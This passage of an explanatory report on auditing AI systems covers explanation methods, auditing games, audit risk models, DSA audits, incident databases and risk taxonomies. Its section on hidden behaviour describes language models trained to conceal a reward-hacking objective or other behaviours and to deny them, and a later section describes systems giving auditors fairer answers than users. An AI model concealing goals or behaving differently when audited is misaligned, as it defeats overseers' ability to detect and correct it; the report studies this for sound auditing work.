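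They then applied three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the parts of an image that affected the result. Concept activation measures how much the result depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Training-point ranking finds the training images that most influenced the result.

When the researchers knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, feature attribution usually highlighted it. But the method also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not rely on it. Feature attribution and concept activation both performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

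The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and only some participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. These were the median ratings for the flawed models:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
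| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

No participants conclusively rejected a flawed model without a warning, and among those who were warned, only the concept activation group did. The explanations still helped somewhat, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3 even without a warning. But people who saw training-point rankings also gave the sound models a 3, so that method seems to have made them doubtful in general.

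Professional auditors with more time might do better than this mixed group. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to the study, scores explanation methods differently and argues that some may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. This is compatible with the user study because readers can overlook evidence of a flaw in an explanation. The one method that led people to reject the flawed model required someone to name the right concept first, so an auditor's prior knowledge affects what an explanation can reveal.

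### Searching for hidden behaviour

In a harder test, researchers train a language model to behave in some undesirable way and to deny it, then ask auditors who do not know the behaviour to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes one such "auditing game", in which four teams with different access investigated a model with a concealed reward-hacking objective. Three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

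The game shows that auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective in a model that nobody fully understands. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, especially since the teams may have differed in skill. The same people also cannot play again once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56, which had 14 hidden behaviours between them. One model favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The agent could chat with the model and use one other tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

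With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box method, raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

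Extra access distracted the agent, even though an auditor can in principle ignore it. One white-box tool, intended to make the models more honest, often made them report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted its effort on these false leads. The agent's success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a more capable investigator might use the same tools better.

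Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) examined in *Pando* when internal tools reveal anything beyond a model's own explanations. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that used one to four of ten facts. Some models explained their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

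When the explanations were correct, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by three to five percentage points, while most other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. A real auditor would not know which situation applies. In Google's training run, a model's written reasoning increasingly left out its shortcuts, which suggests that developers may not always know either.

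Other results are more favourable to white-box tools. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. These models matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks that involved finding concealed information. In a later, broader comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, activation oracles were among the best white-box tools but did worse than the leading black-box ones.

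All these experiments used behaviours researchers had implanted through narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool's benefit in such games may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The games also provide little evidence about access to documents and staff, or about retraining a model to reveal dangerous abilities, both of which are important parts of the case for deeper access.

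The success rates still give a rough idea of how much a clean result lowers the risk. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has one is about 4.5% (0.042/0.942). The audit has cut the risk by a little more than half, which is useful but far from an assurance of safety.

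### Using only interpretable models

Auditors would have less need for such searches if companies used models that people could read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed this for high-stakes decisions in a 2019 article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models*. She argued that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. She also argued that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on structured data with meaningful variables.

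The proposal is strong in SmartLoan's case because an auditor could use the points formula to prove statements about every possible applicant without testing any. For example, the auditor could prove that paying off €1,000 of debt always adds exactly one point.

The proposal helps much less with chatbots and systems that read X-rays, because simple models are unlikely to perform as well. A readable formula also still needs an audit, as OXREC's swapped formulas showed. It can rely on a proxy for ethnicity or on incorrect income data.

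### Auditing the development process

Auditors can also work around opacity by examining how a developer builds and changes a system. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors cannot tell from the finished product alone whether it is safe. For example, an attacker who tampers with training data may leave no visible trace in the final model. Manheim and colleagues also suggest that developers predict a model's abilities before training it. An ability that greatly exceeded the prediction would be a warning that the developers understood the model less well than they thought.

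Cen and Alur's discussion of Facebook shows what a process audit could catch. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. An auditor who had read the ranking objective early could have asked the company to justify the weighting, without understanding every calculation that followed from it.

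But Cen and Alur also explain why good procedures cannot guarantee good behaviour. The same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the training method and even the random starting weights. The comparison with medicines supports this caution, because regulators both inspect the factory and require trials of the drug.

Process audits are probably most useful when combined with tests. Records of who uses SmartLoan show whether the auditor's sample resembles its applicants. Change logs show when the developers replaced the model, after which the old test results no longer apply. Training records can show whether the test cases were in the training data. Auditors can use these records to check the assumptions behind the sampling bound, even if they can't interpret the model.

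### A risk in itself and a condition for examining others

A lack of transparency can harm people directly. For example, a rejected borrower who gets no reason may be unable to correct a mistake in her file, even if the rest of the system works well. A lack of transparency also limits what the auditor can establish about performance, fairness, privacy and security.

The second role does not require a fully transparent system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) treats auditability as distinct from transparency and explainability, but says both contribute to it. For example, even if SmartLoan uses the readable points formula, an auditor still needs reliable decision records to measure past approval rates.

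If SmartLoan has the records but refuses to provide them, the auditor should report the refusal under transparency and mark historical fairness as "not assessed", because a pass would suggest that somebody had checked. Failing the system on fairness as well would count one refusal twice and imply that the auditor had found discrimination. Casper and colleagues recommend that audit reports state the access and methods behind their results, so that readers can tell a system that passed a thorough search from one the auditor could barely examine.

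## What makes a risk expected before testing begins

An auditor with a few weeks at SmartLoan cannot test everything equally thoroughly, and most auditors arrive with some idea of where the problems will be. A risk is expected when the auditor has reason to think, before testing the system, that it is present. The reason might be problems in similar systems, a weak control or repeated complaints from applicants. It is not enough that a risk appears on a published list of AI risks, because that shows only that other people thought it worth naming.

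### Expected, severe, proven and residual risks

How likely a risk is and how much harm it would do are separate matters. The ICO found recruitment companies where nobody reviewed the access logs, so an auditor of another recruitment company has some reason to expect the same lapse, although it may never have hurt anyone. OXREC's swapped formulas were a serious fault that few auditors would have predicted, and an auditor who tested only for expected risks would have missed it.

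An expected risk becomes a finding only when testing confirms it in the system being audited. If a quarter of similar hiring tools treated women worse than men, the auditor of the next one has good reason to test for this, but reporting it as a failure before testing would blame the company for problems found in other companies' software.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company applies its controls. SmartLoan's model will probably become less accurate as borrowers' circumstances change. If staff compare its predictions with actual repayments every month and retrain it when the two diverge, much less of that risk remains. An auditor who calls a risk "expected" should therefore say whether they mean the risk before or after controls.

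### The audit risk model

The practice of estimating risks before testing comes from financial auditing. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200), from the International Federation of Accountants, defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially misstated. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Audit risk has three components:

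- **Inherent risk** is the susceptibility to a material error before anyone considers the company's controls. Complex calculations and uncertain estimates raise it.
- **Control risk** is the risk that the company's controls will not prevent the error, or catch and correct it in time.
- **Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss it.

Accountants often multiply them:

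audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent and control risk belong to the company and exist whether or not anyone audits it. The auditor can change only detection risk, so the usual method is to choose an acceptable audit risk and work backwards. Suppose an auditor judges that a lending model like SmartLoan's has an 80% chance of a serious fault before any checks, and that SmartLoan's checks have a 50% chance of missing it. The chance that the fault is there when the auditor arrives is 40%. With a target of 5%:

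detection risk = 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125

The auditor's tests must therefore have no more than a 12.5% chance of missing the fault. The sample size this requires depends on how often the fault causes a recognisable error. If it does so in 1% of applications, the auditor needs a random sample of n applications, with n large enough that the chance of seeing no errors, 0.99ⁿ, is at most 12.5%.

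| Inherent risk | Control risk | Highest permitted detection risk | Applications to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 69 |
| 80% | 50% | 12.5% | 207 |
| 80% | 100% | 6.25% | 276 |
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 299 |

An auditor who knew nothing about SmartLoan would have to use the last row. Knowing something about similar models and the company's checks reduces the work by nearly a third in the worked example, and by far more if the risk is low. However, the audit then depends on the estimates based on that knowledge being right.

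ISA 200 does not require the formula. It mentions that some auditors find such a model useful, lets them express risks in words instead of percentages, and treats risk assessment as a matter of judgement, not precise measurement. Its definition of audit risk excludes the risk of a false alarm, where an auditor reports a misstatement that does not exist. The standard considers this risk "ordinarily insignificant". That assumption is less safe in AI audits, where tools for investigating models can produce many false leads.

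### What auditors may carry over from earlier work

Financial auditors often examine the same client year after year, and auditing standards regulate how they use what they have learned. Under ISA 200, they need not disregard their past experience of the managers' honesty, but they may not accept weaker evidence because of it.

ISA 315, which the Professional Regulatory Board of Accountancy's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised 2019)* (2020) adopts for the Philippines, sets the rules for identifying risks. Auditors may form "initial expectations of risks" as they learn about a company and refine them as the work proceeds. From earlier audits, they can learn which controls were weak, which areas were hard to test, and what errors occurred and how quickly the company corrected them. Before relying on this information, they must evaluate whether it is still relevant and reliable, for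 instance by walking through the systems again. They must also avoid designing procedures that favour corroborating evidence over contradictory evidence.

Suppose last year's auditor found that SmartLoan's software misread the income of self-employed applicants. If the company has since replaced that part of the software, the old finding is a poor reason to expect the same error. It may still be a reason to expect that SmartLoan tests new software on too few self-employed people.

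Severity also matters under ISA 315. A risk can count as "significant" when the likelihood and potential size of a misstatement together put it near the top of the range, before the auditor considers controls. The attention a risk gets therefore depends only partly on how expected it is.

### Online platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules for these audits and applies the accountants' three components to legal duties, including duties about algorithms. It defines inherent risk as the risk of non-compliance that arises from the service, its context and the duty itself. A marketplace, for example, probably has different inherent risks from a video platform. The regulation's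 definition of audit risk is wider than ISA 200's because it covers any incorrect conclusion, including false alarms.

Auditors must analyse these risks for every duty before they start testing, and update the analysis if new evidence materially changes it. Where applicable, they must consider earlier audits of the same service and published audits of similar ones. The rules therefore make other companies' results a formal reason to expect a problem. Under the rules, the choice of tests also depends on how strong the company's controls are, and weak controls call for a combination of methods.

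Accountancy firms were well placed to do this work. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, and that financial auditing heavily influenced the audit culture.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) shows what such an analysis looks like. BDO, another accountancy firm, audited the social network X for the period from August 2024 to June 2025 and rated the risks for 76 provisions in words. These are three of them:

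| Duty | Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish contact details for users (Article 12.2) | Low | Medium | Low |
| Explain the main parameters of recommender systems, which choose what users see (Article 27.1) | High | Medium | Medium |
| Send content moderation decisions to a public database (Article 24.5) | High | High | Medium |

BDO's listed sources include X's risk assessment, internal audit reports, the Commission's actions against other platforms, and published audits of similar services. BDO does not explain individual ratings in the table, so readers cannot tell which of these sources led it to expect trouble with recommender systems.

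The ratings also do not follow the accountants' formula, in which higher inherent and control risks lower the permitted detection risk. BDO gives every provision with high inherent risk a medium detection risk, and gives low detection risk only to provisions with low or medium inherent risk. It may have rated how easily it could miss a problem, but that does not show how thorough its tests had to be. Control risk is medium for 69 of the 76 provisions, so it can have done little to direct the work.

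BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions because the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X over them. They include the rules on deceptive design and on the public archive of advertisements. An open investigation is about as strong a reason to expect a problem as an auditor could have. BDO explained that it lacked documentation of the Commission's reasons and criteria, but this is not a convincing reason to test nothing, since an auditor can check whether an advertising archive works without seeing the Commission's file. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) had already criticised "illegitimate audit gaps" in the previous round.

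### Turning experience into a probability

Risk ratings such as "high" and "medium" are hard to check against experience. An auditor with a record of earlier audits can instead calculate a prior probability, which is an estimate, made before testing, of the chance that a system has a problem. Suppose an auditor has examined 50 hiring tools and found a material disparity between groups in 12 of them. The raw rate is 24%. A common adjustment adds one imaginary tool with a disparity and one without, so that a short record never produces an estimate of 0% or 100%. The adjusted estimate for the next tool is 13/52, or 25%.

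The auditor then runs a test that detects 80% of real disparities and raises a false alarm for 5% of the tools that have none. Among 400 such tools, the results would on average be:

| | Test reports a disparity | Test is clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No disparity | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Total | 95 | 305 | 400 |

Of the 305 tools with a clean result, 20 have a disparity, so a clean result lowers the probability of a disparity from 25% to about 7%. If the test flags a disparity, the probability rises to 84% (80 of 95). The probability after a flag depends heavily on the starting probability. If only 2% of earlier tools had had a disparity, the same flag would raise the probability to only about 25%, and the auditor would need to confirm the result before reporting it.

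The 25% already combines inherent and control risk, because the 50 earlier tools had whatever checks their makers had put in place. Multiplying it by a separate control risk would count those checks twice. Multiplying it by the test's 20% detection risk gives an audit risk of 5%, which is the chance, before the test, that the tool has a disparity and the test misses it. The risk after a clean result is higher, at 7%, because a clean result excludes the 95 tools that the test flagged, and the 20 missed disparities are a larger share of the 305 that remain.

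Fifty tools are also a small sample. Even if they were a random selection of similar tools, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The chance of a disparity after a clean result would then be between 3% and 11%.

Base rates are starting to appear for the DSA. KPMG (2026), one of the auditing firms, compared the first two rounds of audits and found that the share of negative results fell from 11% to 6%, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The 6% reflects what auditors concluded, so an auditor should not treat it as the chance that a platform is breaking a given rule. BDO's report shows that auditors may reach no conclusion on the provisions where a breach is most likely.

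### Where AI differs from company accounts

Accountants can use money as a common unit for deciding which errors are material. AI auditors have no common unit for measuring an unfair ranking or a misleading explanation. The DSA rules let auditors choose their own materiality threshold, which they must state in words or numbers, and tell them to base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* describes auditors taking different approaches to the same duties on recommender systems, and argues that without consistency the audits cannot meaningfully assess how well platforms reduce risk. In the United States, *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, reports that commenters disagreed about whether independent AI audits are possible before people agree on criteria. The agency still recommended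 requiring them for high-risk systems.

A missing threshold undermines the base rate as well as the verdict. Suppose 12 of the 50 hiring tools had an impact ratio below 0.80, but 24 had one below 0.90. The prior is then 25% or 48%, depending on which threshold the auditor uses. This is a serious objection to borrowing other auditors' verdicts, but it is less serious if they also recorded the ratios, because a later auditor can apply a single threshold to all of them.

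Past systems may also differ from the new one. If 20 of the 50 tools scored video interviews and nine of those had a disparity, while the other 30 screened CVs and three had one, the raw rate is 45% for video tools and 10% for CV tools. A new tool that interviews candidates by chat belongs to neither group. EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) warns that identifying systemic risks relies on known risks and may not account for "new or unprecedented events", as does BDO's report on X. Under the audit risk model, an auditor can respond cautiously by setting inherent risk at 100% for an unfamiliar system and testing more, but more testing helps only with faults that the auditor's tests could reveal.

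The formula is also easy to misuse because its factors are often related. A company with careless controls may keep poor records, which make the auditor's tests less reliable too. Suppose inherent risk is 80% everywhere, but half the companies are careful and half are careless:

| | Control risk | Detection risk |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies | 20% | 2.5% |
| Careless companies | 80% | 22.5% |
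| Average | 50% | 12.5% |

Multiplying the averages gives the target of 5%. The true figure is 7.4%, because the auditor's tests are weakest at the companies where faults most often get past the controls. Multiplying still works if detection risk means the chance of missing a fault that has already got past the company's controls, which is 18.5% here. Auditors therefore need to estimate detection risk from such faults. They should also avoid repeating the company's own checks, which would probably miss the same faults.

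### When a company can predict what the auditor expects

These calculations assume that the system behaves the same way during the audit as it does for ordinary users. But a company could give the auditor fairer answers than it gives its users. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies whether prior knowledge helps an auditor notice this.

A prior here means the range of models that an auditor can reasonably expect to see, given what the auditor knows about the task. It differs from a base rate, the probability that something is wrong. In the main approach, the auditor collects cases with known correct answers, such as posts that a moderation system should clearly allow, and checks whether the company's answers are plausible as well as fair.

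They proved that this fails if the company knows the auditor's prior, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. The prior must also be close to the truth, or the auditor may accuse an honest company. In experiments on employment records and photographs, a private set of cases limited how much unfairness a company could hide. On an easy task, this amount shrank towards zero as the auditor used more cases. On harder tasks, the company could always hide some unfairness, because even honest models make many mistakes and the auditor has to tolerate a wider range of answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues deliberately made the auditor's task hard by assuming that the company can recognise every audit query and sees them all before answering. An auditor whose queries look like ordinary use may do better.

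Auditors need secrecy, which is harder to maintain when they draw their expectations from published reports that companies can also read. An auditor can still use the reports to decide which duties to examine, as the DSA rules intend, and keep the test cases private.

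## How auditors build a knowledge base of risks

To estimate how likely a new hiring tool is to treat groups unequally, an auditor needs a record of what earlier audits tested and found. A knowledge base is an organised, updated record that auditors reuse, covering risks, their mechanisms, tests and past findings. SmartLoan's auditor could use one to look up how lending models have failed before, how to test for each failure, and how bad a result must be to count as a problem.

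Auditors draw on five main kinds of material, and each has gaps.

| Material | What an auditor gets from it | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and standards | Duties the company must meet | Tests, thresholds and new kinds of system |
| Question catalogues | Detailed points to check | How often each problem occurs |
| Incident databases | Harms that have happened | Slow or scattered harms, and those outside English-language news |
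| Published case decisions | Reasoned answers to disputed questions | Systems that attracted no controversy |
| The auditor's own findings | Tests that worked, with results | Sectors and systems the auditor has never examined |

### Laws, standards and question catalogues

It makes sense for auditors to start with the law because clients face penalties for breaking it. But the EU's AI Act requires only "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that it does not define how to assess them. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess the impact of their AI systems but does not list the risks to look for. An auditor who had read only these two documents would know that SmartLoan must be accurate, but not which applicants to test it on.

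Technical standards will supply some of the missing detail. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, expect the AI Act's standards to be mostly technical and, where fundamental rights are at stake, to prescribe only procedures. They also object that private organisations write most such standards and charge for access, though they note that a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice might change this.

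Laws also go out of date. Every binding framework that Galdon Clavell and colleagues examined was finalized before or around the time that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software, came into wide use.

The Netherlands Court of Audit had to combine several sources to build the framework it later used on nine government algorithms. Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues explain in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* that data protection law and existing frameworks for governance and IT controls already covered much of what the framework needed. The hardest part was the model and its data, where most of the innovation was taking place. The team also held sessions with officials, academics and auditors to agree on terms such as "bias" and "algorithm", which lawyers and data scientists used differently. It then tested the framework on three algorithms, ranging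 from decision trees to facial recognition, and published it as a spreadsheet.

Question catalogues go into more detail. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) presents the AI Assessment Catalog of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, which covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each, the assessor first works out how much protection the application needs, then examines several narrower risk areas. Reliability, for example, has separate areas for ordinary cases, robustness, catching the model's errors, estimating uncertainty and managing change over time.

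For each risk area, the assessor analyses the risk, sets an objective, chooses criteria, reviews the company's measures and reaches an overall judgement. At SmartLoan, the objective might be to treat men and women similarly, and the criterion might be an impact ratio of at least 0.80. The catalogue sorts measures into four groups. SmartLoan could take one measure from each: more representative training data, a change to the model, manual review of borderline cases, and monthly monitoring.

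Poretschkin and colleagues leave many criteria to the assessor because they depend on the application. Software that reads job applications needs different criteria from software that inspects car bodies. The German original dates from July 2021, before ChatGPT, so an auditor assessing a chatbot would have to add to it.

*Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of checklists on AI and data protection, reproduces another catalogue, PLOT4ai, which consists of 86 "threat cards". Each card pairs a question with advice. One question is whether people with disabilities can use the interface, and another is whether the sensors or other channels that supply live data could fail. Developers can use the cards before they have built anything, but an auditor needs evidence for each answer. The cards give no failure rates, so a question about the source of random numbers looks as pressing as one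 about unrepresentative data.

### Incident databases

Incident databases provide evidence that a harm has happened. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes groups of articles from a news platform and uses language models to identify incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor.

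These totals are a poor measure of how complete each database is. The OECD's software groups articles over four days, so it may count later coverage of an event as a new event. The AI Incident Database relies on a small group, with 123 named contributors supplying 84% of its submissions.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions an incident must meet to enter a database. Somebody has to be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident. Because an incident must pass every stage, differences in the chance of passing each one multiply. Suppose a shocking chatbot reply has an 80% chance of passing each stage, while an unfair credit decision has a 40% chance. About 26% of the chatbot replies would reach the database, but only 0.4% of the credit decisions.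 If both were equally common, the database would contain 64 times as many shocking chatbot replies as unfair credit decisions.

Their example of a harm that is unlikely to be recorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. So if SmartLoan's auditor searches the databases for similar lenders and finds nothing, that is very weak evidence that such lenders are fair.

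Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note that the media favour surprising or controversial incidents, and that people submit only a tiny fraction of media reports to incident databases, nearly all of them in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) finds that Tesla's and Facebook's systems appeared most often in the AI Incident Database, with about 6% of incidents each. It also warns that people classify incidents inconsistently, and recommends regular audits of the databases.

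The number of entries is also a poor measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. But a few of the 2025 entries described broad patterns, and the 12 together represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations, which is at least a five-thousandfold increase over 2024.

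Neither figure shows whether chatbots became more dangerous, because that depends on how many such conversations took place. If harmful replies tripled from 100 to 300 while relevant conversations rose from one million to six million, the rate would have halved. Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use separately, and giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

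A fall in reported incidents is not reassuring. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, argues that public attention increases reporting, but that journalists may lose interest in incidents as AI becomes routine. It suggests that underreporting is by far the larger effect.

Companies' own disclosures do little to fill these gaps. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, then compared 1,901 of them with US securities filings from the companies involved. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Companies reported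 fewer than 2% of incidents themselves.

This pattern is unsurprising because US rules require companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, not all harms to other people. Language models did most of the classification, but their labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents.

There may be better incident records that auditors cannot see. The AI Act provides for companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish these reports. Public entries are often too brief to help an auditor design a test. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups, for which the recorded cause was "distributional bias". An auditor can learn from such an entry that chatbots sometimes do this, but not how it happened.

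### Published case decisions

Statistics cannot settle every question in an audit. For example, they can show that the number of children someone has helps predict errors in welfare payments, but not whether a city should use that number to choose whom to investigate. The Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit asks committees of experts and affected parties to judge such questions in particular cases, and publishes their reasoning. Meuwese and colleagues, who all have roles in the organisation, call this practice "algoprudence", by analogy with jurisprudence.

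One committee examined a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to select welfare recipients for re-examination. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), the committee accepted age, missed appointments with the city and type of household as selection criteria. It rejected postcode, gender, low literacy, number of children and officials' ratings of a person's assertiveness, among others. Its reasons included discrimination by proxy, subjectivity and the lack of a real connection to the purpose of the check. It also judged the model too complex to explain, and advised cities to combine algorithms with expert selection and random samples.

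Other cities can reuse this reasoning if their circumstances are similar enough. Meuwese and colleagues compare Rotterdam's model with one that Amsterdam tested on new welfare applications. Amsterdam's model calculated a score for each characteristic and added them up, which made it easier to explain. The objection to the complexity of Rotterdam's model therefore applies less strongly to Amsterdam's, but the objections to particular characteristics still apply. The committee also assumed that re-examination was a strict check, and would have allowed more characteristics if the aim had been to offer help. An auditor who reuses the committee's conclusions should confirm that this assumption holds in the new case.

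Algorithm Audit chose the Rotterdam case partly because it was controversial and partly because journalists had obtained unusually detailed documents about the model. Published decisions will therefore tend to cover notorious, well-documented systems. These decisions are not binding, and Meuwese and colleagues leave open who should be entitled to issue them. The Rotterdam committee did not assess governance or data quality because it thought existing guidance on these subjects was adequate, even though journalists had found that the model's training data were unrepresentative.

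Some published audits include a test that others can run. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines an algorithm that the Dutch student finance agency used between 2012 and 2023 to check whether students were entitled to their grants. The audit covered more than 250,000 students and used an open-source tool that looks for groups with unusual results, without requiring auditors to specify which groups to compare. The tool found disparities affecting students with a non-European migration background. Since these disparities were already known, the result shows that the tool can detect a real problem, but is weaker evidence that it would find a new one.

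### From one finding to a reusable entry

An auditor's own findings are the most detailed material, but they need some work before they are useful for another system. Suppose an auditor finds that SmartLoan's software misread the income of 15 out of 300 self-employed applicants. The auditor could turn this into an entry as follows, with invented thresholds:

1. Record the finding, including the software version, the sample, the auditor's access and the test. The auditor should also record tests that found nothing, because 12 unfair tools mean something very different among 50 than among 500.
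2. State the general risk. "Misreads self-employed people's income" applies to few other systems, while "inaccurate" is too vague to suggest a test. "Makes more errors on valid but uncommon inputs" would also cover a hiring tool that misreads foreign diplomas.
3. List the mechanisms, such as irregular monthly income, an unfamiliar document layout or a form with no space for business expenses. SmartLoan's case may be evidence for only one of these, so the auditor should mark the others as conjectures.
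4. Attach a test and severity thresholds to each mechanism. The auditor might compare the software's figures with the original documents for 300 uncommon cases, and treat an error rate of 1% as moderate and 5% as severe. SmartLoan's 5% would then be severe.
5. Map the risk to legal requirements, such as the AI Act's article on accuracy. The mapping tells a later auditor which rule may be relevant, but a bad result does not by itself prove a breach.
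6. Revise the entry as new audits come in, and retire it if it proves useless or duplicates another. The old entry should stay on file so that people can still understand earlier reports.

The second and fourth steps rely heavily on judgement. One lender's errors are not enough evidence that the same weakness is common in hiring tools, or that 5% is the right threshold. An entry based on a single finding should therefore be provisional.

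### The Eticas taxonomy

The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy is an unusually detailed public example of this process. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say it grew out of audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, including healthcare, finance and law enforcement. In July 2026, they described version 3.0.0, which has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 active subcategories.

Much of this structure depends on how auditors assess each risk. Within bias and fairness, for instance, auditors study unequal outcomes with statistics, demeaning portrayals by analysing content, and bias that builds up over time through long-term monitoring, so each has its own sub-group. Eticas applies the same principle to subcategories, splitting a risk if assessing it would take two different methods and merging two risks if auditors would always test them together.

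Eticas does not seem to apply the rule strictly. Its subcategory for unequal outcomes includes both worse performance for some groups and design that excludes people with disabilities. These need different tests, so a literal reading of the rule would separate them. Keeping them together is still reasonable because both describe the same kind of harm, but another auditor following the rule could produce a different list.

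Eticas also separates what auditors can reuse from what they must produce for each audit.

| Layer | Contents | Example at SmartLoan |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Audit process, taxonomy and grading rules | The definition of unequal outcomes |
| Technology-specific core | Tests, measures and thresholds for a class of system | How to measure unequal outcomes in automated decisions |
| Sector annexes | Adjustments for a particular sector | Any changes needed for lending |
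| Project | The system, its data and the auditor's access | SmartLoan's applicants and their results |

An auditor starts with the project and takes definitions and tests from the other layers. This saves time and makes audits easier to compare, but a badly chosen threshold in the technology-specific core would affect every audit that used it.

Eticas marks each entry as emerging or established. An established entry has a stable definition, links to outside frameworks and a list of mechanisms. Of the 70 active subcategories, 32 are established and 38 emerging. Eticas has run its full grading process on only some subcategories in two categories, so an entry can be established without Eticas having shown a complete test for the risk.

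Eticas has changed the list considerably. Version 0.3.0 had seven public categories and none for AI agents. Eticas added agents as an emerging category in version 1.1 and promoted it in version 1.2, after testing some of its methods. It has also retired 25 subcategories, whose old web addresses redirect to current entries. Under the rules Eticas published with version 1.4.0, the first part of the version number increases when a change breaks existing identifiers. An audit report should therefore state which version the auditor used.

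Galdon Clavell and colleagues also checked their taxonomy against the 12 generative AI risks listed by NIST. It covered seven directly and four partially, but not intellectual property. They report this as a gap instead of claiming a weak match, and advise auditors to use another framework for it.

### From a disclosure rate to a grade

Eticas uses leaks of personal data to illustrate its grading. At the time, the taxonomy listed three mechanisms for this risk. A model might disclose data entered in its context, reproduce data memorised in training, or reveal one customer's data to another. Eticas has tests for the first two and leaves the third blank, so an auditor can see that nobody has covered it.

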